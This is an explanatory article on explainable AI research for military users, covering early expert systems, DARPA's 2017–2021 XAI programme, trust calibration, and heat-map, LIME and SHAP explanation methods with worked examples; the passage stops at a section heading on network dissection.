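# Explainable AI research for military use, and what it promises for human trust

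## What explainable AI is and what well-placed trust means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research on how to explain an AI system's behavior to the people who use it, such as why it flagged a vehicle, why it chose a route, or where it tends to go wrong. The work goes back to the medical advice programs of the 1970s, and military agencies have funded much of it. Intelligence analysts have to decide whether to act on a machine's recommendations, as do operators who send out autonomous vehicles. Researchers hope that explanations improve these decisions. Explanations might help people tell good advice from bad, or they might just make people more willing to accept whatever the machine recommends.

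The best-known definition comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense and opened a programme on the subject in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Users would then "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. The definition is demanding because explaining a single recommendation can meet only the first requirement. The other two concern the system as a whole, including its behaviour in cases the user has not yet met. Because the aim is appropriate trust, a rise in trust does not by itself count as success.

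### Black boxes and kinds of explanation

People can see a black-box model's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. An engineer can see every number inside a deep neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings a computer adjusts by training on examples) and still be unable to explain why the network labelled a photograph "truck". A small decision tree is easier to follow because it is a short series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can trace.

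One common way to explain a complex model is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its behaviour and interpret the surrogate instead. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes the explanation of black boxes in these terms and concludes that the most popular methods therefore often lack rigorous guarantees. A surrogate can agree with the original model on nearly every input but differ on the one that matters to the user.

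Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes how the model works in general. Suppose an image classifier marks a vehicle as a rocket launcher. A local explanation might highlight the long tube on its roof. A global one might be that the classifier relies heavily on long tubes and confuses launchers with lorries carrying pipes. An analyst who sees only the highlighted tube will probably find it reassuring, since the tube is there. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA's programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) warn that explaining a particular case does not give the same information as explaining the whole system. The user ultimately needs a good mental model, or personal understanding, of how the system works. Researchers can test this by asking the user to predict what the system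 will do next.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Mueller and colleagues show how much the two can differ with an example in which a program's makers might justify its advice by pointing out that the country's best physicians contributed to it. That may persuade a doctor to adopt the program, but it doesn't explain how the program reached a particular diagnosis or when it is likely to fail. Users can judge only plausibility by looking at an explanation. Checking faithfulness requires an experiment on the machine, such as removing the tube from the picture to see whether the label changes.

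### From printed rules to learned models

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs, worked through if-then rules that people had written by hand, so it could print the rules it had used. Scott, Clancey and colleagues gave the motive in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, writing that experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Mueller and colleagues cite some evidence of demand for explanations, a ranking of 15 desirable abilities in medical diagnostic programs in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

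Winning users' acceptance was a goal of explanation from the start, but not the only one. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, held that trust grows from a clear description of how a system derived its results as well as from their quality. He also wanted explanations to help users notice when a case lay beyond a program's narrow expertise, which would give them a reason to refuse its advice.

Printed rules served neither purpose very well. One MYCIN rule was that an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. The program could display the rule, but nothing in it recorded why living in the valley should matter.

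The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program built at MIT, had the same gap. It set doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) sorts their questions into those about method ("How do you calculate your body store goal?"), requests for justification (why reduce the dose temporarily?) and confusion over terms, such as whether "stable" kidney function could mean stably abnormal. The trials were informal and Swartout did no formal analysis, but they showed that a record of the program's steps could answer only the questions about method. A program can run correctly without containing the medical reasoning behind its code.

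The printouts show the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. When the Advisor explained how it had allowed for a patient's thyroid condition, it printed that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Every line was faithful, because the software generated the text from the code and a log of its execution. But most of it was bookkeeping that barely showed the program was about to cut the dose, and Swartout thought it more likely to confuse a physician than to enlighten one. The alternative at the time was "canned text", a sentence that a programmer wrote to explain each piece of code. It was much easier to read, but if a programmer changed the code without updating the sentence, the explanation would still be clear but would describe something the program no longer did.

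Swartout's remedy, XPLAIN, was to have a second program write the dosing program and record each step. The second program started from an abstract goal (administer digitalis), medical facts (both raised calcium and too much digitalis can make the heart's rhythm unstable) and general principles (give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that worsens its dangerous effects). It broke the goal into smaller and smaller steps until it reached executable code. The explanation routines could then trace back through these steps to give the medical reason for any one of them. DARPA funded a successor project more than twenty years before its 2017 programme. Paris's final report on that project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates the approach with a program that advised people on improving their computer code, and notes that the rationale is critical when a user disagrees with a recommendation.

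Little of this reached practical use. Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" that lasted roughly two decades from the early 1990s, as interest in hand-written expert systems faded.

The term "Explainable AI" dates from that quiet period and comes from a US Army training game. Two surveys, *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), trace its first use to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The game, Full Spectrum Command, put a trainee in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat. The software split each order into smaller tasks, so that "clear building" became securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building, floor by floor and room by room. Trainees could lose sight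 of the link between their orders and what the soldiers did, and the designers worried that trainees would blame the AI for their own failures.

The explanation feature was available during the review after each mission. A trainee could replay the battle, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon: its mission, the mission's status, and the platoon's organisation, size and remaining ammunition. The software answered by filling in sentence templates from its log. The software could not explain why a platoon must secure the perimeter before the assault, because the task descriptions gave the order of the steps but no reason for it, a limitation it shared with MYCIN some thirty years earlier.

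Early versions also covered squads and the smaller fire teams. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep trainees' attention on platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. According to van Lent and colleagues, nobody could spot these departures just by watching the simulated soldiers. The explanations had therefore done what a faithful explanation should do, which is to reveal a flaw that the behaviour hid. It is unknown whether the remaining explanations helped anyone. An Army evaluation in 2003 found that 60 per cent of soldiers rated the game's training value as high, but it did not test the explanation feature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, describes another tool from the same institute, which let simulated entities answer trainees' questions about an exercise.

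All of these systems followed steps that a person had written and another person could read. A machine-learned model instead builds its own internal representation from data, and there is usually no written rule to show the user. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected the new generation of explanation research to struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that users had found inadequate in the early 1980s. Both surveys date the wide use of the term XAI to DARPA's programme, and by then the main difficulty was producing any readable explanation at all.

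### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust and reliance are different, but a study that measures one can easily be mistaken for a study of the other. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research from several disciplines, is the standard source on the difference. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which in the case of machine advice means accepting a recommendation or handing over a task.

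Beliefs about a machine shape a person's trust in it, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but the intention becomes an action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a machine they trust. Questionnaire scores, the usual measure of trust, are therefore weak evidence of what people will do. Even a person's general disposition can be a misleading guide. Lee and See report an experiment in which, contrary to what one would expect, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures in one condition than low scorers did (53.4 per cent against 18.7 per cent).

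Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and it leads to what Lee and See, following Parasuraman and Riley, call misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of that capability, and it leads to disuse. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

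Errors are easier to count when a machine gives advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. One possible cause of overreliance is automation bias, a tendency to follow the machine's suggestion instead of checking it. A person can also overrely by checking carefully and still getting the answer wrong, which would call for better evidence or more training rather than more vigilance.

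Well-placed trust requires more than matching overall trust to overall accuracy. A user who knows that a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, and trusts it to that degree on every image, is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell which images it gets wrong. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution, which is how sharply it distinguishes between levels of capability, and its specificity, which is how closely it attaches to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. An explanation of a single decision ought to improve specificity by lowering trust when the model has relied on the wrong features.

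Lee and See distinguish trust based on automation's performance (what it has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations mostly supply information about process. Lee and See write that people tend to trust automation if its algorithms can be understood and "seem capable" of doing the job. An explanation that is plausible but doesn't accurately reflect how the system works could meet that condition.

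The natural test is therefore how well the person and the machine perform together, and Mueller and colleagues urge researchers to evaluate this whole work system. Researchers call it complementary performance when the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. This is hard to achieve because the person must catch some of the machine's mistakes without rejecting too many of its right answers.

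### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI advises on whether the vehicle in each of 100 images is military or civilian, and its advice is right for 80 of them.

Without explanations, a user accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Since there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. The user therefore scores 82, from 72 right answers accepted and 10 wrong ones rejected. When the designers add persuasive explanations, the user accepts 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Acceptances rise from 82 to 96, but the score falls from 82 to 80 (78 plus 2).

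| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, out of 100 | 82 | 96 | Looks like success |
| Right advice rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 2 | Success |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 | Failure |
| Correct final answers, out of 100 | 82 | 80 | Failure |
| Margin over the AI alone | 2 | 0 | Failure |

If a study measured only how often people took the advice, these explanations would look successful. A trust questionnaire or a rating of how satisfying the explanations were would quite likely give the same impression. Underreliance fell from 10 per cent of the right answers to 2.5 per cent, but overreliance rose from 50 per cent of the wrong answers to 90 per cent. The gap between how often the user accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice therefore shrank from 40 percentage points to 7.5. Someone who accepted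 every recommendation without looking at any images would also have scored 80.

The table omits the user's unaided score, which is needed to judge complementary performance. If this person would get 75 right alone, the pair achieved complementary performance without explanations but not with them. DARPA's planned measures of satisfaction, mental model, task performance and appropriate trust could in principle detect both outcomes, provided experimenters include enough wrong advice to see how people respond to it.

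The AI's accuracy also affects whether explanations appear to help. If the AI were right on 90 images and the user accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise the score from 86 to 88.75, because there would be fewer wrong answers to accept. The user would be just as bad at catching errors as in the first version, and with or without explanations the pair would score below the AI's own 90. At these acceptance rates, explanations raise the score once the AI is right in about 84 per cent of cases. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore report that explanations improve decisions even when they have nearly stopped people from refusing bad advice.

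Some mistakes also do more harm than others. In the original example, the explanations lead the user to reject right advice 6 fewer times and accept wrong advice 8 more times. They help overall only if accepting a wrong answer does less than three-quarters of the harm of rejecting a right one. That might be true for an analyst choosing which images deserve a second look, but it is much harder to believe if the next step after an answer of "military" is a strike.

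## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2015–2021

DARPA wanted explanations that would improve people's decisions, and it planned from the start to test them on users. The agency formulated the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. It invited proposals on 10 August 2016. The invitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the lack of explanations partly to AI's success, since the learned models that replaced costly and brittle early systems worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, calls explainable AI essential if "future warfighters" are to manage their machine partners well.

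### The analyst and the operator

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of video, images and other data and recommends items to look at. The analyst decides which to investigate further and which to report as evidence. DARPA listed three difficulties with this job: false alarms, drift in the model over time, and working out whether each item supports or contradicts a hypothesis. Explanations could plausibly help with the first two, but it is less clear how they would help with the third. If the software flags two trucks at a loading bay, it can show which parts of the footage led it to the label "loading", but whether the loading fits the analyst's hypothesis depends on facts outside the model.

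The other user is an operator or test pilot who works with autonomous vehicles. After the vehicle flies a series of simulated missions, it explains its behaviour in a review, and the operator decides which tasks to delegate to it in future. Conditions in the field often differ from those in the design specification, and commanders may want to use the vehicle for missions its designers did not foresee. An explanation of the vehicle's past behaviour is therefore of little use to the operator unless it also helps predict what the vehicle will do in other situations.

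DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), which answered bidders' questions, described the user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. DARPA planned to recruit people of average expertise for the later tests and did not ask teams to tailor explanations to different levels of knowledge. The programme was unclassified and the first test problems did not have to concern defence, so most of its experiments could use stand-ins for the analyst and the operator.

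DARPA also excluded the general problem of trust between people and machines from the programme. It would fund research on "how explanations create trust", but not on other ways of earning trust, such as letting users see a system's track record. The phrase "create trust" does not quite match the aim of appropriate trust, because a good explanation of a bad system should reduce trust.

### Phases, teams and money

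The programme began in May 2017 and was planned to last four years. In Phase 1, planned for 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on a problem it chose. In Phase 2, planned for 30 months, a government evaluator would set common problems and compare the systems. The Naval Research Laboratory took on that role. DARPA wanted problems that would suit several approaches rather than a test tailored to each project.

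The programme funded 11 development teams and a separate psychology team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of its interest in the psychology of explanation. Each development team had to build both an explainable model and an interface to present the model's explanations to a user. Gunning (2017) described the teams' plans in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

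| Lead organisation | Problem area | Initial plan |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Deep networks that generate explanations, with some explanations chosen to suit the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained model, which yield a causal account in narrative form |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | A mix of neural networks, grammars and logic, with explanations at three levels |
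| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Explanations that help test pilots decide whether to accept a system |
| PARC | Autonomy | A cognitive model of a drone's learned behaviour, with interactive training |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | New reinforcement-learning methods that are easier to explain |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Answers to questions about images and films, with the evidence for each answer |
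| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Answers to questions about images, with arguments for and against the alternatives |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analysis | Probabilistic logic models that users can explore and correct |
| Texas A&M University | Data analysis | A simple model that mimics a deep one |
| Rutgers University | Data analysis | Examples that teach the user how a classifier decides |

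DARPA's published cost figures are estimates from before the work began, and actual spending may have differed. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told prospective bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. At those rates, 11 teams would have cost about $35 million to $88 million over four years, not counting the psychology team or the evaluator.

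### Three ways to make a model explainable

DARPA suggested three strategies and left teams free to combine them or to propose something else.

Deep explanation keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a component that produces explanations. One option was to train a second network to write the explanations, much as researchers already trained networks to caption photographs. Gunning's example was a sentence identifying a downy woodpecker by its black-and-white colouring and the red spot on its head. DARPA noted that the second network might write such sentences without explicitly identifying the features that the first network uses. The sentence would then sound right even if the red spot had not influenced the label.

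The second strategy was to learn interpretable models, whose structure people can follow directly. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules learned from data, and models of cause and effect. Such a model serves as its own explanation, provided the user can follow it.

In model induction, a program changes a model's inputs, observes the outputs and fits a surrogate that roughly reproduces the pattern, leaving the original model unchanged. DARPA liked this strategy because it could work with almost any machine-learning system. Charles River Analytics planned a more elaborate version. Its software would look for familiar concepts inside a trained network, systematically include or remove them, and record how the output changed. It would then build a causal model from the results and present it to the user as a narrative. For a classifier that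 recognises rocket launchers, for example, the software could test how much the label depends on the tube on the roof.

DARPA also suggested that model-induction methods might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This was risky for a programme about well-placed trust, because a plausible story can be false. In its answers to bidders, DARPA wrote that an explanation only had to give users an understandable rationale and did not have to persuade them that it was correct.

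*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) quotes Adamson's criticism that the programme fundamentally assumed researchers could demonstrate how AI decisions might be explained. DARPA acknowledged that none of its examples was a complete solution. But its planned measures of success all concerned the user's response, and none directly checked whether an explanation was faithful. Tests of the user's mental model came closest, since people who have been misled about a system should be worse at predicting it. These tests are still indirect, because a person can learn to predict a system by watching it and ignoring its explanations.

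### The dispute over accuracy

DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. A chart in its call for proposals showed neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. The programme aimed to make methods more explainable while keeping most of their accuracy, and to give future developers a range of options between the two extremes.

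In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected the premise and reproduced DARPA's chart as an example of "blind belief" in a myth. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units. She also asked whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep-learning model and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. DARPA had not presented the chart as an experimental result, and Gunning labelled its explainability axis "notional" in his slides. Still, the chart reflected an assumption that shaped the programme, so Rudin had good reason to ask for evidence.

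Rudin's evidence comes mainly from structured data, where each column of a table has a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance on a fixed dataset by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more, because they could then find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. After several rounds of correction, the most accurate models were simple ones. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

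She also objected to explaining black boxes at all. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time, the user does not know in which cases it disagrees. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended building an interpretable model from the start.

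DARPA's position was closer to Rudin's than her language suggests. Its call cited Bayesian rule lists, which Rudin had helped to develop, as a promising direction. But it described such methods as worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal", whereas Rudin argues that researchers who expect a loss of accuracy often never try to build an interpretable model.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data, and it calls the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model a false one. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she argues that designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. Her case for interpretable models is therefore strong for an analyst who works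 from tables of shipping records but less certain for one who works from drone footage. DARPA's programme concentrated on images, video and simulated vehicles.

The programme's results also weakened the idea of a fixed trade-off. Its managers came to believe that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance. Guided Zoom, a related technique from the Berkeley team, compares the visual evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it learned from in training, and can correct the decision. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's summary of the results, Turek reports that the technique raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 per cent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. These gains are modest, and they came from adding an explanation method to a deep network, so they do not show that simple models can match deep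 ones on images. They also show only that the classifier improved, and an analyst could find its remaining errors just as hard to catch as before.

### How explanation was supposed to lead to appropriate trust

The IHMC team worked out how a good explanation might lead to better decisions, and how to test each step. Its members included William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations decades earlier. His web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, lists the group's publications. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the measures.

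In their model, a user first receives some instruction and forms a rough mental model of the task and the AI. The system then makes recommendations and explains them. If the explanations are good and the user finds them satisfying, they improve the user's mental model. A better mental model helps the user perform the task well and trust the system appropriately. In the diagram Gunning presented, an explanation may at first produce either trust or mistrust, which later gives way to appropriate trust and then to appropriate use.

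Hoffman and colleagues describe this sequence as a hypothesis, and it could fail at any point. A user might like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or understand the system well but have no time to use that understanding. Gunning and Aha allow for such failures, writing that a mental model may improve or reduce performance and that trust may be appropriate or inappropriate. A high score early in the sequence is therefore weak evidence about the later steps, so researchers have to measure each step separately.

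Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not build the system should judge goodness, using a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it, and a questionnaire measures it with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail."

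To validate the questionnaire, the team asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Most respondents were researchers, and only one identified as a test pilot. The team counted both "essential" and "useful" as support and converted the answers to a scale from −1 to +1. Computer scientists averaged 0.60, but respondents with doctorates averaged 0.43, below the critical value of 0.50 the team cited. The team still considered the agreement reasonably high, and dropped one statement that many people had found confusing.

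They then asked eight students and junior researchers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was only marginally significant in such a small group. The bad explanations lacked detail and contained irrelevant material and some false statements, so it is unclear which of these faults the volunteers noticed. A fluent, detailed but false explanation might still have scored well.

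One of the nine draft statements was "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. This is close to the programme's main goal, but it measures what users believe about their own judgement. A user who accepted 18 of 20 wrong answers, as in the earlier invented example, could sincerely agree with it.

To assess users' mental models, DARPA proposed testing whether they understood individual decisions and the model as a whole, and whether they could name its strengths and weaknesses. Users would also predict what the system would do next and how they could intervene. These tests are harder to pass on confidence alone, because an experimenter can compare users' predictions with what the system does. IHMC also recommended that users explore difficult boundary cases, including ways to fool a neural network.

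Performance tests would measure whether explanations improved users' decisions, and would include some artificial tasks to assess what users had understood. Gunning's list of measures described trust much more briefly, as "Appropriate future use and trust". To quantify this, an experimenter needs to know when the system was right and when the user relied on it. The last item, which DARPA treated as extra credit, was whether users could find and correct the system's errors. DARPA expected that most machine-learning techniques of the time could not support this.

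### The four experimental conditions

Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the evaluations, which began in the autumn of 2018. Users would perform a task with:

- the explainable system, with its explanations turned off;
- the same system, with an explanation for every recommendation or action;
- the same system, with only partial explanations;
- a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself.

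Comparing the system with and without explanations isolates their effect, because the underlying model stays the same. Partial explanations help show which features matter. Comparison with the state-of-the-art system shows what users lose if the explainable model is less accurate. Suppose users make 80 correct decisions with an explainable system, 75 when its explanations are off, and 83 with a more accurate system that has no explanations. The explanations add five correct decisions, but users would still do better with the more accurate system.

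The list has no condition in which people work without AI, so an experiment that followed it exactly could not establish complementary performance. The list also does not specify how often the system should be wrong, and a test with very few errors would reveal little about whether people reject bad advice.

DARPA planned three levels of testing, which differed in how much human effort they required. Developers could run automated checks whenever they liked. They could test explanations perhaps once a month on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and run more intensive experiments with users once a year. Automated checks would have taken by far the least effort, but by 2019 Gunning and Aha had concluded that researchers must judge explanations by how they help people, which requires psychological experiments.

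### What changed, and what became of the software

During the programme, DARPA dropped the common test problems, which were the main way to compare the teams' methods directly. Without them, one team's explanations might appear to work better than another's because its task was harder, its AI made more mistakes or its users knew more about the subject.

The computational model of explanation did not succeed either. DARPA had asked the psychology team to turn its theories into software that would predict how effective an explanation would be, and to check the predictions against the development teams' results in each year of Phase 2. A working model could have let developers discard poor explanations before recruiting anyone to test them. The programme's managers eventually judged the model "a bridge too far". The programme did produce a scoring system for the design of user studies, which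 could help researchers spot a weak experiment but not predict its result.

The intended audience also widened beyond the end users on whom DARPA's call had concentrated. Turek also lists developers, who use explanations to debug a system, and policymakers and regulators, who need to know whether its decisions meet their requirements. One tool from Carnegie Mellon, for example, helps people detect whether someone tampered with a classifier during training. Developers and analysts need different things from an explanation, because a developer who finds a fault can change the model, while an analyst usually has to decide whether to accept the output as it is.

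The final product was to be a toolkit of machine-learning and interface modules for building future explainable systems. DARPA wanted teams to deliver source code, preferably open-source, and expected others to refine the modules for defence or commercial use. It told bidders that no team would integrate all the technologies into one system, and it described its talks with possible military users as informal. The toolkit was thus meant for software developers, and someone would still have to build and test a finished system before an analyst or operator could use it.

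### What the user studies found

The teams' studies involved about 12,700 people, according to Turek. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85 per cent, completed them on their own, for instance on Mechanical Turk. Large online studies are a reasonable way to compare many versions of an explanation, but they are less informative about how a trained analyst would behave with more time, more knowledge and more at stake. Turek does not break the total down by expertise.

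His summary includes the finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases. This supports the programme's central hope, because it is what should happen if explanations help people to refuse bad advice. But he gives no effect size and does not report how many studies found it. "Helpful" might also mean that users understood an error better, which is useful but does not show that they rejected it.

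Other findings show that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need help, and that the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. An analyst with hundreds of images to review might do better with a short warning on the doubtful ones than with a full explanation of each. Turek also reports that measures can change over time, so a questionnaire after one short session may not predict how people will use a system over months.

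Two of Turek's findings concern people's attitudes. Users prefer systems that explain their decisions, and they trust a system significantly more if they can also give it advice, as the Berkeley team found with self-driving cars. Neither finding shows that trust became more accurate. The only report his slide cites for the takeaways dates from May 2019 and covers Phase 1, so it is hard to tell how much the takeaways draw on the later experiments.

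Turek gives no pooled estimate of how explanations affected trust across the programme. One would have been difficult to calculate and interpret because the studies used different tasks and systems. In a broader analysis not based on the programme's own data, Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, but it means that explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the combined figure does not separate trust in correct advice from trust in incorrect advice.

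## Explaining a classifier to an analyst: heat maps, surrogate models and examples

An analyst whose software labels a vehicle "rocket launcher" has to decide whether to believe it. To help, researchers have used heat maps to highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced the label, fitted a simple surrogate to the complicated model, named the patterns that individual neurons respond to, and shown similar pictures from the training data. DARPA-funded teams tested several of these explanations on people, usually by asking them to predict what the model would do, which tests their mental model of it. Far fewer experiments measured whether people then relied on the model more wisely.

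### Heat maps

A heat map colours a picture by how much each area contributed to the label. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods for making one in *Grad-CAM* (2017). It works on convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect patterns. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records where the filter's pattern appears. One filter might respond to long cylinders and another to wheels.

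To explain the label "launcher", Grad-CAM first estimates how much each feature map matters to that label. It calculates how fast the label's score would rise if each number in the map rose slightly, and averages these gradients over the grid:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here *y* is the label's score, *A* is the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

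$$H_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose the cylinder map has a weight of 0.5 and the wheel map a weight of −0.3, perhaps because wheels are more typical of lorries. A cell where the cylinder map is 2 and the wheel map is 1 gets 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and shows up brightly. A cell where the cylinder map is 0 and the wheel map is 1 gets −0.3, which becomes zero. The analyst therefore sees only the evidence for the label.

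The map also shows which part of the image affected the network's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the map highlights the launch tube, the network may have learned to recognise launch tubes, or it may respond to any long dark shape. A classifier that confuses launchers with lorries carrying pipes could produce much the same map for both.

Models that answer questions about pictures often provide something similar, called an attention map. It shows the weights the model uses to select parts of the picture before it answers.

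### LIME and SHAP: simple models of complex ones

LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, fit a simple surrogate to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For a picture, the software divides the image into regions, makes many copies with some regions hidden, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then looks for the simple model *g* that best reproduces the classifier *f*:

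$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each *z* is an altered copy, and *D* is its distance from the original. The weight π makes copies closer to the original count more, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complicated surrogates to keep the explanation short.

In an invented example, the picture has only two regions, the tube and the parade ground behind the vehicle. Distance is the number of hidden regions, and σ is set so that hiding one region halves the weight. Hiding both then cuts it to a sixteenth. The surrogate adds up one number for each visible region, and Ω is not needed because there are only two regions.

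| Visible regions | Classifier's score for "launcher" | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube and parade ground | 0.92 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Tube only | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Parade ground only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.0625 | −0.22 |

The best fit is −0.22, plus 0.66 if the tube is visible, plus 0.46 if the parade ground is visible. The tube matters most, but the classifier also relies heavily on the parade ground, perhaps because its training photographs of launchers came from parades. This gives the analyst good reason to distrust a confident label on any vehicle on parade.

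The table also shows the surrogate's limits. It is close to the classifier on the original picture, but it gives an impossible negative score when both regions are hidden. It also doesn't show how the regions work together. The tube raises the classifier's score by 0.30 on its own and by 0.72 when the parade ground is visible, but the surrogate gives it a single effect of 0.66.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides up the score with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It averages a region's contribution over every order in which the regions could appear:

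$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all regions, and *S* is a set of regions already visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in *S* come before region *i*. In the example, the tube gets 0.51, the average of 0.30 and 0.72, and the parade ground gets 0.31, the average of 0.10 and 0.52. These add up to 0.82, the difference between the scores with everything visible and with nothing visible.

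For the same classifier and the same picture, LIME gives the tube a score of 0.66 and SHAP gives it 0.51. The methods measure slightly different things, so neither figure is wrong, but an analyst who sees only one can't know that. Both scores also depend on what the software puts in place of a hidden region. A vehicle with a grey patch over its roof is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it classifies real vehicles.

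### Network dissection: naming neurons

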